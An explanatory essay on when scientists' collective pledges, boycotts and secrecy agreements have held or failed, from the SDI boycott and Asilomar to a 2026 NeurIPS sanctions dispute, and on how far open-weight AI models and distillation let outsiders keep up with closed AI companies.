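Pay is the easiest of these to observe but the hardest to interpret, because a company with more money may pay everyone more. The second row would give the clearest answer. A company could test it by having junior staff direct the agents of senior colleagues who are on holiday, then comparing the results with those of an ordinary fortnight. The company would have good reason to keep the answer secret, since its researchers could use it to judge how much to demand.

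## When scientists' pledges have held and when they have failed

Researchers can use their leverage only if enough of them withdraw together, and each has a reason to wait for the others. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gives each member of a group a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will, and shows how much the outcome can depend on one person.

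Suppose 100 researchers are considering a boycott of a company, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must join before they will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The researcher with threshold 0 starts alone, the one with threshold 1 joins, then the one with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 have joined. But if the second researcher is slightly more cautious and has a threshold of 2 instead of 1, the boycott stays at one member, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to join.

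The average threshold is almost the same in both groups, 49.50 in the first and 49.51 in the second, but an outsider would conclude that the first group was angry and the second indifferent. A boycott that fails to spread is therefore weak evidence that researchers don't care about its cause.

### What a conditional pledge can do

A conditional pledge solves this problem. Suppose an organiser asks each member of the second group to sign a promise to act if enough others do, and lets them choose the number. Once all 100 have signed, each has 99 others, and nobody asked for more. All the promises take effect at once, so the gap at threshold 1 no longer matters. The organiser has to keep the names secret until then, because an employer could otherwise punish the first people to sign.

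Keeping the group together is harder. Suppose all 100 are taking part when the researcher with threshold 50 drops out. The one who wanted 99 companions now has only 98 and leaves, so the one who wanted 98 has only 97 and leaves too. This continues until only the 50 people with the lowest thresholds remain. Others leave only if people notice the first departure, which gives organisers an awkward reason not to check whether signers are keeping their word.

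A pledge with more signers than it needs can survive a few desertions, but its signers are also more tempted to desert. In the earlier example of 100 paid testers, the company gave way only if at least 60 refused the work. If exactly 60 sign a conditional pledge, none of them gains by going back to work, because that would save $5,000 but lose a result worth $20,000. If 76 sign, any one of them can take the fee and still see the results published.

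A penalty can remove the temptation to break the pledge. If breaking it cost a tester more than $5,000, perhaps in a lost grant, keeping it would be the better choice no matter how many others had signed. Scientists can rarely fine one another, but funders, journals and professional societies can withhold things that scientists need.

### The boycott of Star Wars funds

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His proposal led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. In 1985, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". The American Physical Society (APS) has the text on its website. The signatories called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous". They feared that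 taking its money would lend it their universities' names when its managers wanted prestigious institutions to impress Congress.

The pledge was unconditional, so the first signers risked refusing alone. Counting signatures by department probably helped to persuade others, because a physicist who was waiting for half the department to sign could see when it had. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physicists had signed by the end of September 1985, as Physics Today reported that November. By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students around the country had signed, and the pledge had majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*.

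The narrow demand probably helped too. The Union of Concerned Scientists commissioned a telephone poll of 549 physicists, in which 54% called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed. But more of them approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber, so a pledge against all military research would presumably have attracted fewer signatures. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott as a social movement, argues that the scientists chose language that challenged military research at universities while fitting in with existing institutions.

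SDI's officials had a good answer to the boycott. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the programme's head, told Physics Today that only a small percentage of people in technical and engineering fields had signed, and that very little SDI research was basic research. Companies and government laboratories did most of the work. Their scientists had little control over who funded their projects, and for some of them signing the pledge would have been almost a promise to resign. About a dozen well-known scientists therefore sponsored a separate letter that laboratory staff could sign to ask Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, without pledging to refuse money.

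The people who signed the original pledge to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) were often not the people SDI wanted to hire. The director of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of faculty members had shown some interest in SDI contracts, mostly specialists in microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams. A theorist who studied galaxies could refuse SDI money without losing anything. The pledge also went further than the views of most physicists, since 77% of those polled favoured basic laboratory research on SDI.

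The pledge carried no formal penalty for breaking it, so the organisers had to rely on conscience and the opinion of colleagues. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina shared their concern about SDI but objected to this pressure. He argued that academics should judge one another's work on its merit, and that universities suffer when colleagues also judge whether its cause is just. This is a drawback of any voluntary boycott, because peer pressure is often its only means of enforcement. At Cornell, some opponents of SDI had wanted to ban the research from campus but gave up the idea.

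Scientists also faced pressure not to sign. Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's nominee for head of research, told senators in July 1985 that he was "not particularly interested" in giving Pentagon money to outspoken opponents of its aims, even for basic research. A physicist who already depended on Pentagon funding could therefore lose more than SDI money by signing.

The boycott did not stop SDI's budget from more than doubling between 1985 and 1987, and Physics Today observed that the military was funding a growing share of physics research even as more physicists signed. Congress did hold the programme back, granting roughly three-quarters of what Reagan requested for 1986 and two-thirds for 1987. The petitioners can claim some credit, because they made it hard to argue that scientists were united behind SDI. But legislators also wanted to cut the deficit, and many worried about the treaty that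 limited missile defences. In 1987 an APS panel with access to secret data concluded that at least another decade of research was needed to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work. Sceptics in Congress could use this finding in ways they could not use a refusal to apply for grants.

Physicists who signed the pledge withheld their labour and their endorsement from SDI. The programme could do without nearly all of the labour, but the endorsement was harder to replace. SDI's supporters evidently wanted scientists' endorsement too, since they formed a rival committee of about 90 scientists in 1986.

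### Publishing boycotts

Scientists write and referee papers for journals without pay, and their universities then buy subscriptions to those journals. In 2000 the biologists Harold Varmus, Patrick Brown and Michael Eisen tried to use the journals' dependence on scientists. They circulated an open letter for what became the Public Library of Science (PLOS), asking publishers to make research papers free within six months of publication. Signers pledged that from September 2001 they would publish in, edit, review for and personally subscribe to only those journals that agreed.

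Almost 34,000 scientists from 180 countries signed the letter. Only a few publishers did as they asked, and most signers carried on as before in September. Keeping the promise would have meant giving up most of the leading journals in biology. A young biologist who turned down *Cell* or *Nature* might lose a job to someone who had published there, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise. With so many signers, none had reason to think that one more paper in *Nature* would make a difference.

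The organisers then started their own journals, with $9 million from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. *PLOS Biology* appeared in October 2003 and was free to read. The failed pledge had at least shown them how many potential authors and readers they had.

The boycott of Elsevier, the largest scientific publisher, began with a blog post by the mathematician Timothy Gowers in January 2012. Gowers objected to Elsevier's prices, its sale of journals in large bundles, and its support for American bills such as the Research Works Act, which would have stopped government agencies from requiring free access to the research they funded. Another mathematician, Tyler Neylon, set up a website, The Cost of Knowledge, where researchers could promise to withhold their papers, their refereeing or their editorial work from Elsevier, or all three.

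By the end of February more than 7,000 people had signed, and Elsevier withdrew its support for the Research Works Act. The bill's sponsors dropped it the same day. Elsevier also made older papers in many of its mathematics journals free. These early concessions cost Elsevier little. It kept its bundles, and its profit margin stayed above 30%.

In 2016 the psychologists Tom Heyman, Pieter Moors and Gert Storms checked whether signers in psychology and chemistry had kept their promise not to publish with Elsevier. About 38% had broken it. Some of the other 62% may have given up little, because they published little or rarely used Elsevier's journals. Refereeing is harder to check than publishing, since reviewers are usually anonymous.

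The Elsevier boycott seems to have held better than the PLOS pledge, probably because signers could publish with many other companies. They also chose their own commitments, so a student who needed an Elsevier paper could promise only not to referee. But most papers now have several authors, so a professor who had signed might have to choose between breaking the promise and keeping a student's best work out of the journal the student wanted. Many people would reasonably put the student first.

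AI researchers have boycotted publishers before. In 2001, forty editors and board members of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned because its publisher charged too much and restricted access. They moved to the free *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which soon became one of the field's leading journals. These forty people achieved more by running a new journal than most mass petitions do, though it helped that they were the editors and that authors cared more about them than about the old title.

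In 2018 more than 3,000 researchers promised not to submit to, review for or edit *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that would charge readers. They already had free places to publish, so the pledge was easy to keep. It had little effect because the publisher could still launch the journal in January 2019 with papers from people who had not signed, including scientists from other fields who liked the name *Nature*.

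### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

NeurIPS depends on volunteers much as a journal does. For its 2025 conference, NeurIPS (2025) counted 21,575 submissions and 21,921 technical reviewers. Researchers in China write a large share of the papers. By one count, they presented more than researchers in the United States that year, and Tsinghua University overtook Google as the largest contributor, according to The Wire China. In March 2026 Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott, and NeurIPS changed the rule they objected to before the week was over:

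- Monday 23 March: The foundation that runs NeurIPS published its handbook for authors. It wrote that US law prohibited it from providing services, including peer review, to people representing sanctioned institutions, so it could not accept their papers. A link led to a government search tool that covered several sanctions lists. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC were among the companies barred, as The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported.
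- Wednesday 25 March: The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers or provide any academic services to NeurIPS. If the conference did not correct its mistake, the CCF would remove it from its list of recommended venues, according to Guangming Daily.
- Thursday 26 March: Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, announced that she would not referee for NeurIPS, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) recounts. Two Tencent researchers had also declined senior roles, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). NeurIPS posted a first, vague response.
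- Friday 27 March: The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists, stopped accepting applications for money to attend the conference. It also announced in the China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026) that applicants for its projects could no longer present NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements. Soon afterwards, according to a Reuters report by Baptista, NeurIPS apologised and narrowed the rule.

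The link in the handbook was a legal error. Americans may not provide services to anyone on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN), but the linked search tool also covered a list of Chinese companies that the US government associates with the military, including Huawei and SMIC. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) explains that this second list only stops Americans from trading in the companies' shares and does not restrict reviewing their papers. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never intended to go beyond what the law required.

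The error explains why NeurIPS could give way so easily. It had almost nothing to lose by conceding, so under the earlier inequality even a weak threat should have been enough. NeurIPS dropped only restrictions that the law had never required, and it kept refusing papers from institutions on the SDN list. Nobody knows whether the same pressure could have made it risk breaking the law.

Pressure probably explains the quick reversal, since authors had until May to submit and NeurIPS could have taken weeks to consult its lawyers. Whose pressure mattered is less clear. CAST acted only hours before the apology, and NeurIPS had already responded once, so the CCF's call on Wednesday and the criticism from researchers outside China may have mattered more. The CCF's threat also gave NeurIPS a better reason to change the rule, because doing so would avoid the punishment, whereas CAST kept its measures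 in place even after the reversal.

The call to stop reviewing probably did not threaten NeurIPS's ability to function, although *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that it did. If each paper needs four reviews, reviewers in 2025 had about 3.9 each. If a fifth of them had left, the rest would have had 4.9, which is unpleasant but manageable. If a fifth of the papers had gone too, the load would have returned to 3.9. The boycott was more dangerous to the conference's reputation, since researchers go to NeurIPS to meet the best people in their field, many of whom are Chinese.

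Unlike the organisers of the SDI and PLOS pledges, the Chinese bodies could penalise researchers who ignored the boycott by denying them travel money and credit towards future projects. This makes the case a poor model for a voluntary movement. CAST also has close ties to the Chinese state, and it acted without asking its members to sign anything. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier NeurIPS conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit, for fear that people in China would see it as "politically incorrect" and that it would harm their careers. We therefore can't infer from their absence whether they supported the boycott.

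Even this enforcement had gaps. CAST's statement allowed papers to earn recognition if a Chinese society evaluated them separately. The CCF had downgraded another conference, IJCAI, but Chinese researchers still submitted the most papers to it, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026). Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to speak at NeurIPS in Sydney on 8 December. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) calls him the first scholar at a mainland Chinese university or institute to give an invited lecture at the main conference.

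### Secrecy over nuclear fission

A boycott can survive some defections, but an agreement to keep a discovery secret may fail after one. Leo Szilard learned this in 1939. German chemists had just reported that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was working on the same question, and suggested that physicists outside Germany keep such results secret.

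Joliot-Curie's group published in *Nature* in March that fission released neutrons. Szilard and his colleagues in New York held back their own papers and tried again to persuade others to do the same. Several British physicists were willing to cooperate, but Joliot-Curie refused. Some of the news had already reached American newspapers, and he had no assurance that every other laboratory would keep quiet. The New York group then published too. On 22 April the Paris group estimated that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. Two days later, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German army about the possibility of a new explosive.

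Joliot-Curie's decision to publish was reasonable if others were going to publish anyway, because by staying silent he would have lost the credit without keeping the secret. A conditional pledge might have reassured him, but every capable laboratory would have had to sign it, and any of them could still have broken it quickly.

The second attempt, in 1940, worked much better. In June the *Physical Review* published the discovery of element 93, now called neptunium, and British scientists protested that publishing such work could help Germany. The physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send uranium papers to a committee, which advised the editors whether to delay them. Scientists no longer had to trust one another's self-restraint, because the leading journals would refuse a physicist who wanted to publish.

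The journals also recorded when each paper arrived. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent their first papers on plutonium to the *Physical Review* early in 1941, and the journal published them in 1946 with the original dates. An author could therefore keep quiet for five years and still get credit for being first, which removed much of the disadvantage that Joliot-Curie had faced.

The war also helped maintain secrecy, since most of the physicists involved wanted to keep the bomb from Germany and many soon worked for the government. But the secrecy was imperfect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

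### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, for example by putting genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists, acting as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and joining bacterial DNA to that of animal viruses.

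As far as anyone knows, biologists observed the pause for the seven months until a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. About 150 people attended, most of them scientists. They agreed to end the pause for most experiments and match precautions to the risk. Riskier work would take place in more secure laboratories and use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They wanted to put off the most dangerous experiments for longer.

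The pause required much less of scientists than a permanent ban would have. Everyone could expect it to end soon, and biologists had plenty of other work in the meantime. Only a limited number of laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another. Several people who signed the letter, including Berg, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had developed the new methods themselves, so they were giving up their own lead.

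Funders also backed the scientists. Berg's committee had asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to oversee the field, and the NIH set up an advisory committee that autumn. In Britain, the Medical Research Council told its own laboratories to comply. In 1976 the NIH issued rules based on the Asilomar agreement, and any laboratory that broke them risked losing its grants.

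Enforcement mattered more once labs were racing to clone genes. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to clone the gene for rat insulin, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The funder's rules did not prevent the breach, but they gave the team a strong reason to correct it.

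Asilomar is the most encouraging precedent for researchers who want AI developers to hold back dangerous work, and some of the conditions are similar. Few organisations can train a frontier model, and their senior people know one another. But the biologists at Asilomar depended on public funders with no financial interest in the experiments. Most frontier AI researchers depend on the companies they would be asking to stop, and an employer that wants the work to continue will not punish people for doing it. A government could take the NIH's place only if its rules also covered privately funded work, which the NIH's rules did not.

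### Enforcement, cost and the size of the demand

The size of a group is a poor predictor of whether its members will keep a promise. Eleven biologists started the pause that held best, while the PLOS pledge lacked credibility despite its 34,000 signatures. A promise is more likely to last when scientists give up little by keeping it or lose a lot by breaking it. The easiest way to reduce what they give up is to ask for a shorter commitment, as Berg did, or to preserve their credit for the work, as the *Physical Review* did.

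Keeping a pledge is also different from achieving its aim. Physicists may well have kept their pledge to refuse SDI money, but the programme did not need most of them. Elsevier and NeurIPS made concessions before many signers had given up anything, probably because they lost little by doing so. Researchers facing an AI company would do best with a small group that the company cannot quickly replace, a conditional pledge, and a funder or new employer so that they can afford to keep it. The forty editors who left *Machine Learning* came closest to this combination, since they already had another journal to move to.

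| Case | Group size | Enforcement | Cost to signers | Target's dependence on them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDI boycott, 1985–86 | 6,500 faculty and students | Opinion of colleagues | Low for most, high for those with military grants | Low for labour, higher for endorsement | SDI kept growing, though Congress granted less than Reagan asked |
| PLOS letter, 2000–01 | Almost 34,000 | None | High, the loss of most leading journals | High if signers had acted | Most did not keep the pledge; the organisers founded new journals |
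| Elsevier boycott, 2012 | More than 7,000 in the first weeks | None | Moderate, since other publishers were available | Moderate | Early, cheap concessions; 38% of signers checked later published with Elsevier |
| NeurIPS dispute, 2026 | Members of two national bodies | Loss of travel money and career credit | High for Chinese researchers | High, for papers, reviewers and reputation | NeurIPS corrected the rule in four days but kept the SDN restriction |
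| Fission secrecy, 1939 | A few laboratories | None | Loss of credit for a discovery | No target; every laboratory had to comply | Failed when one group published |
| Fission secrecy, from 1940 | Most American nuclear physicists | Journals delayed papers | Lower, because journals recorded the dates | No target; authors needed the journals | Largely held, though Flerov noticed the silence |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | 11 who signed, and the laboratories in the field | Backing from funders | Seven months' delay to some experiments | No target; laboratories needed the funders | Held, and led to binding rules for funded research |

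## Whether open science can check a closed rival

Researchers who publish openly can do some good even if nobody joins them. But a closed company can read everything they publish, while they can't read what the company keeps to itself. Let P be the number of useful methods that are public, and S the number that only the company knows:

company's knowledge = P + S

outsiders' knowledge = P

The gap between them is S, however large P becomes. Suppose the company knows 100 methods and keeps 40 of them secret:

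| What happens next | Company knows | Outsiders know | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Outsiders publish 10 new methods | 110 | 70 | 40 |
| Outsiders rediscover 10 of the secrets and publish them | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| The company publishes 10 of its secrets | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The company can use discoveries that outside scientists publish, so these leave its lead unchanged. To narrow the lead, outsiders have to reproduce what the company kept private or remove its reason for secrecy, and do so faster than it makes new private discoveries. If the company has 40 secrets and adds ten a year while outsiders rediscover ten a year, it still has 40.

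Researchers can also know a method but lack the compute to make full use of it. Epoch AI points out that if a company has ten times as much compute as its rivals and they all adopt the same efficient method, it keeps its tenfold advantage. Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Publishing such a method can therefore widen the gap in capability.

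Outsiders can check a company's power without fully catching up, because the company can no longer charge a monopoly price for anything they reproduce. Scientists have done this before in genetics, cryptography and structural biology.

### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. Most of the money came from the US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories would automatically release every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters, preferably within a day, and put the finished sequence in the public domain.

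In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the company that made the leading sequencing machines announced a private venture, later called Celera, to rival the public genome project. They planned to finish within three years for at most about $300 million, sell subscriptions to the data and patent 100 to 300 genes. Within days the Wellcome Trust raised its commitment to the public project to £205 million. The public project later brought forward its deadline for a rough draft to the spring of 2000.

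The public project's daily data releases helped Celera too, as the two-line model predicts. When both sides published their drafts in February 2001, Celera had read the genome about five times and added public data worth nearly three more readings. Academics could download only limited amounts of Celera's sequence and could not pass it on.

But the public project was producing the same data Celera wanted to sell, so nobody needed to buy the genes it released. Celera kept the genes it sequenced first under its own terms until the public project released them, which took two years at most. The economist Heidi Williams later found that these genes attracted 20–30% less research and product development than other genes. Venter left Celera in January 2002, the public project finished in April 2003, and in 2005 Celera gave its sequence to a public database.

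Openness worked against Celera because the public project had at least as much money. A free database containing only a tenth of the genome would have left Celera most of its market. Competition from Celera probably also helped the public project finish sooner. It helped, too, that the human genome stays the same. An AI company replaces its best model every few months, so outsiders who reproduce one soon have another to reproduce.

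### Public cryptography

Until the 1970s, most serious cryptographers in the West worked in secret for governments, especially for the US National Security Agency (NSA). In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key even if others listen to everything they send. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT invented RSA, a practical system in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the recipient can read it. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, and the inventors offered their paper to any reader who sent a stamped envelope.

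British government cryptographers had already discovered both ideas. Clifford Cocks found the equivalent of RSA in 1973 and Malcolm Williamson found the key exchange in 1974, but Britain kept their work secret until 1997. The Americans reproduced this secret work without knowing that it existed. It took them only a few years because they mostly needed time to think. They relied on a few salaries, some public grants and ordinary university computers.

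The NSA could not stop academic researchers from publishing work on cryptography. In July 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society that presenting such research might break arms export rules, but Hellman presented his group's work that October. From the early 1980s the NSA settled for a voluntary arrangement under which researchers could send it their papers for review before publication. Export controls continued to limit the use of strong encryption in products until 2000.

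Academics took much longer to uncover some other secrets. In 1974 designers at IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attack, but kept it secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Shamir published it around 1990. Governments also kept their advantage in work that needed expensive machines. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman estimated that a computer able to break the US standard cipher in a day would cost $20 million. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one that took a few days for less than $250,000. Governments had lost their monopoly on designing codes two decades earlier because that work was cheap to replicate.

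A researcher may need only a blackboard to come up with a good idea for training an AI model, but showing that the idea works at the frontier takes compute that few outsiders have.

### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in 2020. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team working from little public information came close to reproducing it within seven months. DeepMind published its own code soon afterwards.

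DeepMind was less open with the next version. On 8 May 2024, DeepMind and its drug-design sister company, Isomorphic Labs, described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*. The model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. *Nature* normally expects authors to share their code, but it accepted a written outline of the algorithm instead. Scientists could use the model for non-commercial work through a free website, which at first limited them to ten predictions a day and did not let them enter drug molecules of their own choice.

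More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest to *Nature*. One was Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper and had asked for the code but not received it. About a week after publication, as the criticism spread, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It did so on 11 November. Anyone could download the code, but Google gave the weights only to academics whose requests it approved. The terms banned commercial use and the training of similar models on AlphaFold 3's predictions.

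Other groups had already begun to rebuild the model from the published description. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August, and the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. Six days after DeepMind's release, a group at MIT published Boltz-1 with its weights and training code, under a licence that allows commercial use. In October 2025, OpenFold, a consortium of academics and companies, released a preview of OpenFold3, which is also open to commercial use.

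DeepMind made its promise before any of these copies existed, so the protest probably mattered more to it than the competition. It wanted biologists to accept AlphaFold 3 as science, and they were complaining that nobody could check it. To gain that acceptance, DeepMind gave academics a copy of the model, but it did not give one to drug companies. Independent groups then supplied copies that drug companies could use.

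Other teams could replicate AlphaFold 3 because training it was cheap and the most important data, the structures in the Protein Data Bank, were already public. Training took about 20 days on 256 Nvidia A100 chips, which would cost about $250,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A frontier language model costs over a thousand times as much to train, and its developer does not publish the training data.

### How far open-weight language models trail

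At the end of 2026, the best open-weight language models are about three to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on who measures and how. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and counts the days since a public closed model first reached that score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

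Epoch AI uses its own index and allows for uncertainty in the scores. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. *How far behind are open models* looks at 17 tests separately and measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score, such as 50%, to when an open one does.

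Others measure one skill at a time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate results for hacking and for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Mozilla used METR's figures for how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate falls to 50%.

| What was measured | Lag in months |
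|---|---|
| Index of many tests, 3 December (Raschka) | 3 |
| Index of many tests, January to May (Epoch AI) | 4 |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 |
| Tests with public questions (*How far behind are open models*) | 4–6 |
| Tests with private questions (*How far behind are open models*) | 8–10 |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | 4–7 |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | 7 |

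Some of the differences come from definitions. If Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, its estimate would rise from four months to six. The date matters too, because an open model falls another day behind every day until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

The difference between public and private tests is more worrying. Developers can train their models to do well on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Open models lag further behind closed ones on private tests, which suggests that open developers do this more than closed ones. But testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them slightly badly and lower their scores, so part of the extra lag may be measurement error.

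A model can also be strong overall but weak at one thing. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when it came out, but in the British and American hacking tests that month it scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A lead in hacking can also disappear quickly. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight Chinese model was strong at building complete attacks by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had been five months earlier.

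It isn't clear whether the lag is growing. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking was 6–10 months through most of 2025, then fell to 4–7 months, whereas Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since.

The difference in ability between closed and open models can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, with a lag of 4.4 months, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 2.8.

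These lags still limit the closed companies' power over customers. In September, the best open-weight model in Mozilla's comparison scored three points below the closed leader and cost 60% as much. Mozilla estimated that both open and closed models could do tasks of under eight hours, and that neither could do tasks of more than twelve. Only the closed models could do the tasks in between, and the companies could expect to lose that advantage within months.

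### Who makes the open models

Most of this pressure comes from Chinese companies. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of them. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight releases includes four from 2026, three by Z.ai and one by Moonshot. When *How far behind are open models* repeated its analysis with only Chinese models, recent results hardly changed.

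The lag therefore mostly measures how fast well-funded companies can follow other companies. Moonshot employs its own engineers, buys its own compute and decides what to publish. Its success is weak evidence of what a few hundred university groups could do together.

BLOOM is a better test of a scientific community, though an old one. More than 1,000 volunteer researchers designed this language model in a project coordinated by the company Hugging Face. They trained it in 2022 on a French public supercomputer, using a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, one billion more than OpenAI's GPT-3, but it came out two years later and generally performed worse. Marin, one of today's fully open projects, is about a year behind the best open-weight models of similar size, so the usual comparison between open-weight and closed models understates how far behind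 scientists working in the open are.

### How DeepSeek reproduced reasoning models

The clearest case of openness narrowing the gap also came from a company. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model with reinforcement learning.

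In the two-line model, DeepSeek had moved a valuable method from S to P. University groups could now study reasoning models and train small ones themselves. OpenAI no longer had the only such product, but it too could read DeepSeek's paper.

The gap then opened again. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which closed companies advance and open developers catch up. In December 2024, DeepSeek's previous model, V3, had almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of tests, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5, but OpenAI had already moved on to o1. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, calls the result "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

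### Distillation

Some open developers may be keeping up partly by copying stronger models through distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions, records its answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. The weaker model can pick up abilities that the stronger one acquired through expensive trial and error. The method itself is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that frontier companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, though their terms bar competitors from distilling them.

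Distillation favours the follower more than any other kind of copying, because the leader has little to learn from a weaker model's answers. DeepSeek's own experiments show how much it can transfer. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several smaller models, and Epoch AI compares their scores:

| Model | Parameters in use at a time | Mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
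| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The medium model kept nearly all of R1's skill at mathematics but lost much of its ability on science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. Distillation seems to copy a narrow skill better than broad knowledge. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation cuts a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but does not eliminate it. A developer who wants a model that reasons well across many kinds of tasks probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning.

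American companies say Chinese companies have distilled their models on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later attributed another 28.8 million to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP. In September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

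That month, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. China's commerce ministry rejected the claims as "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

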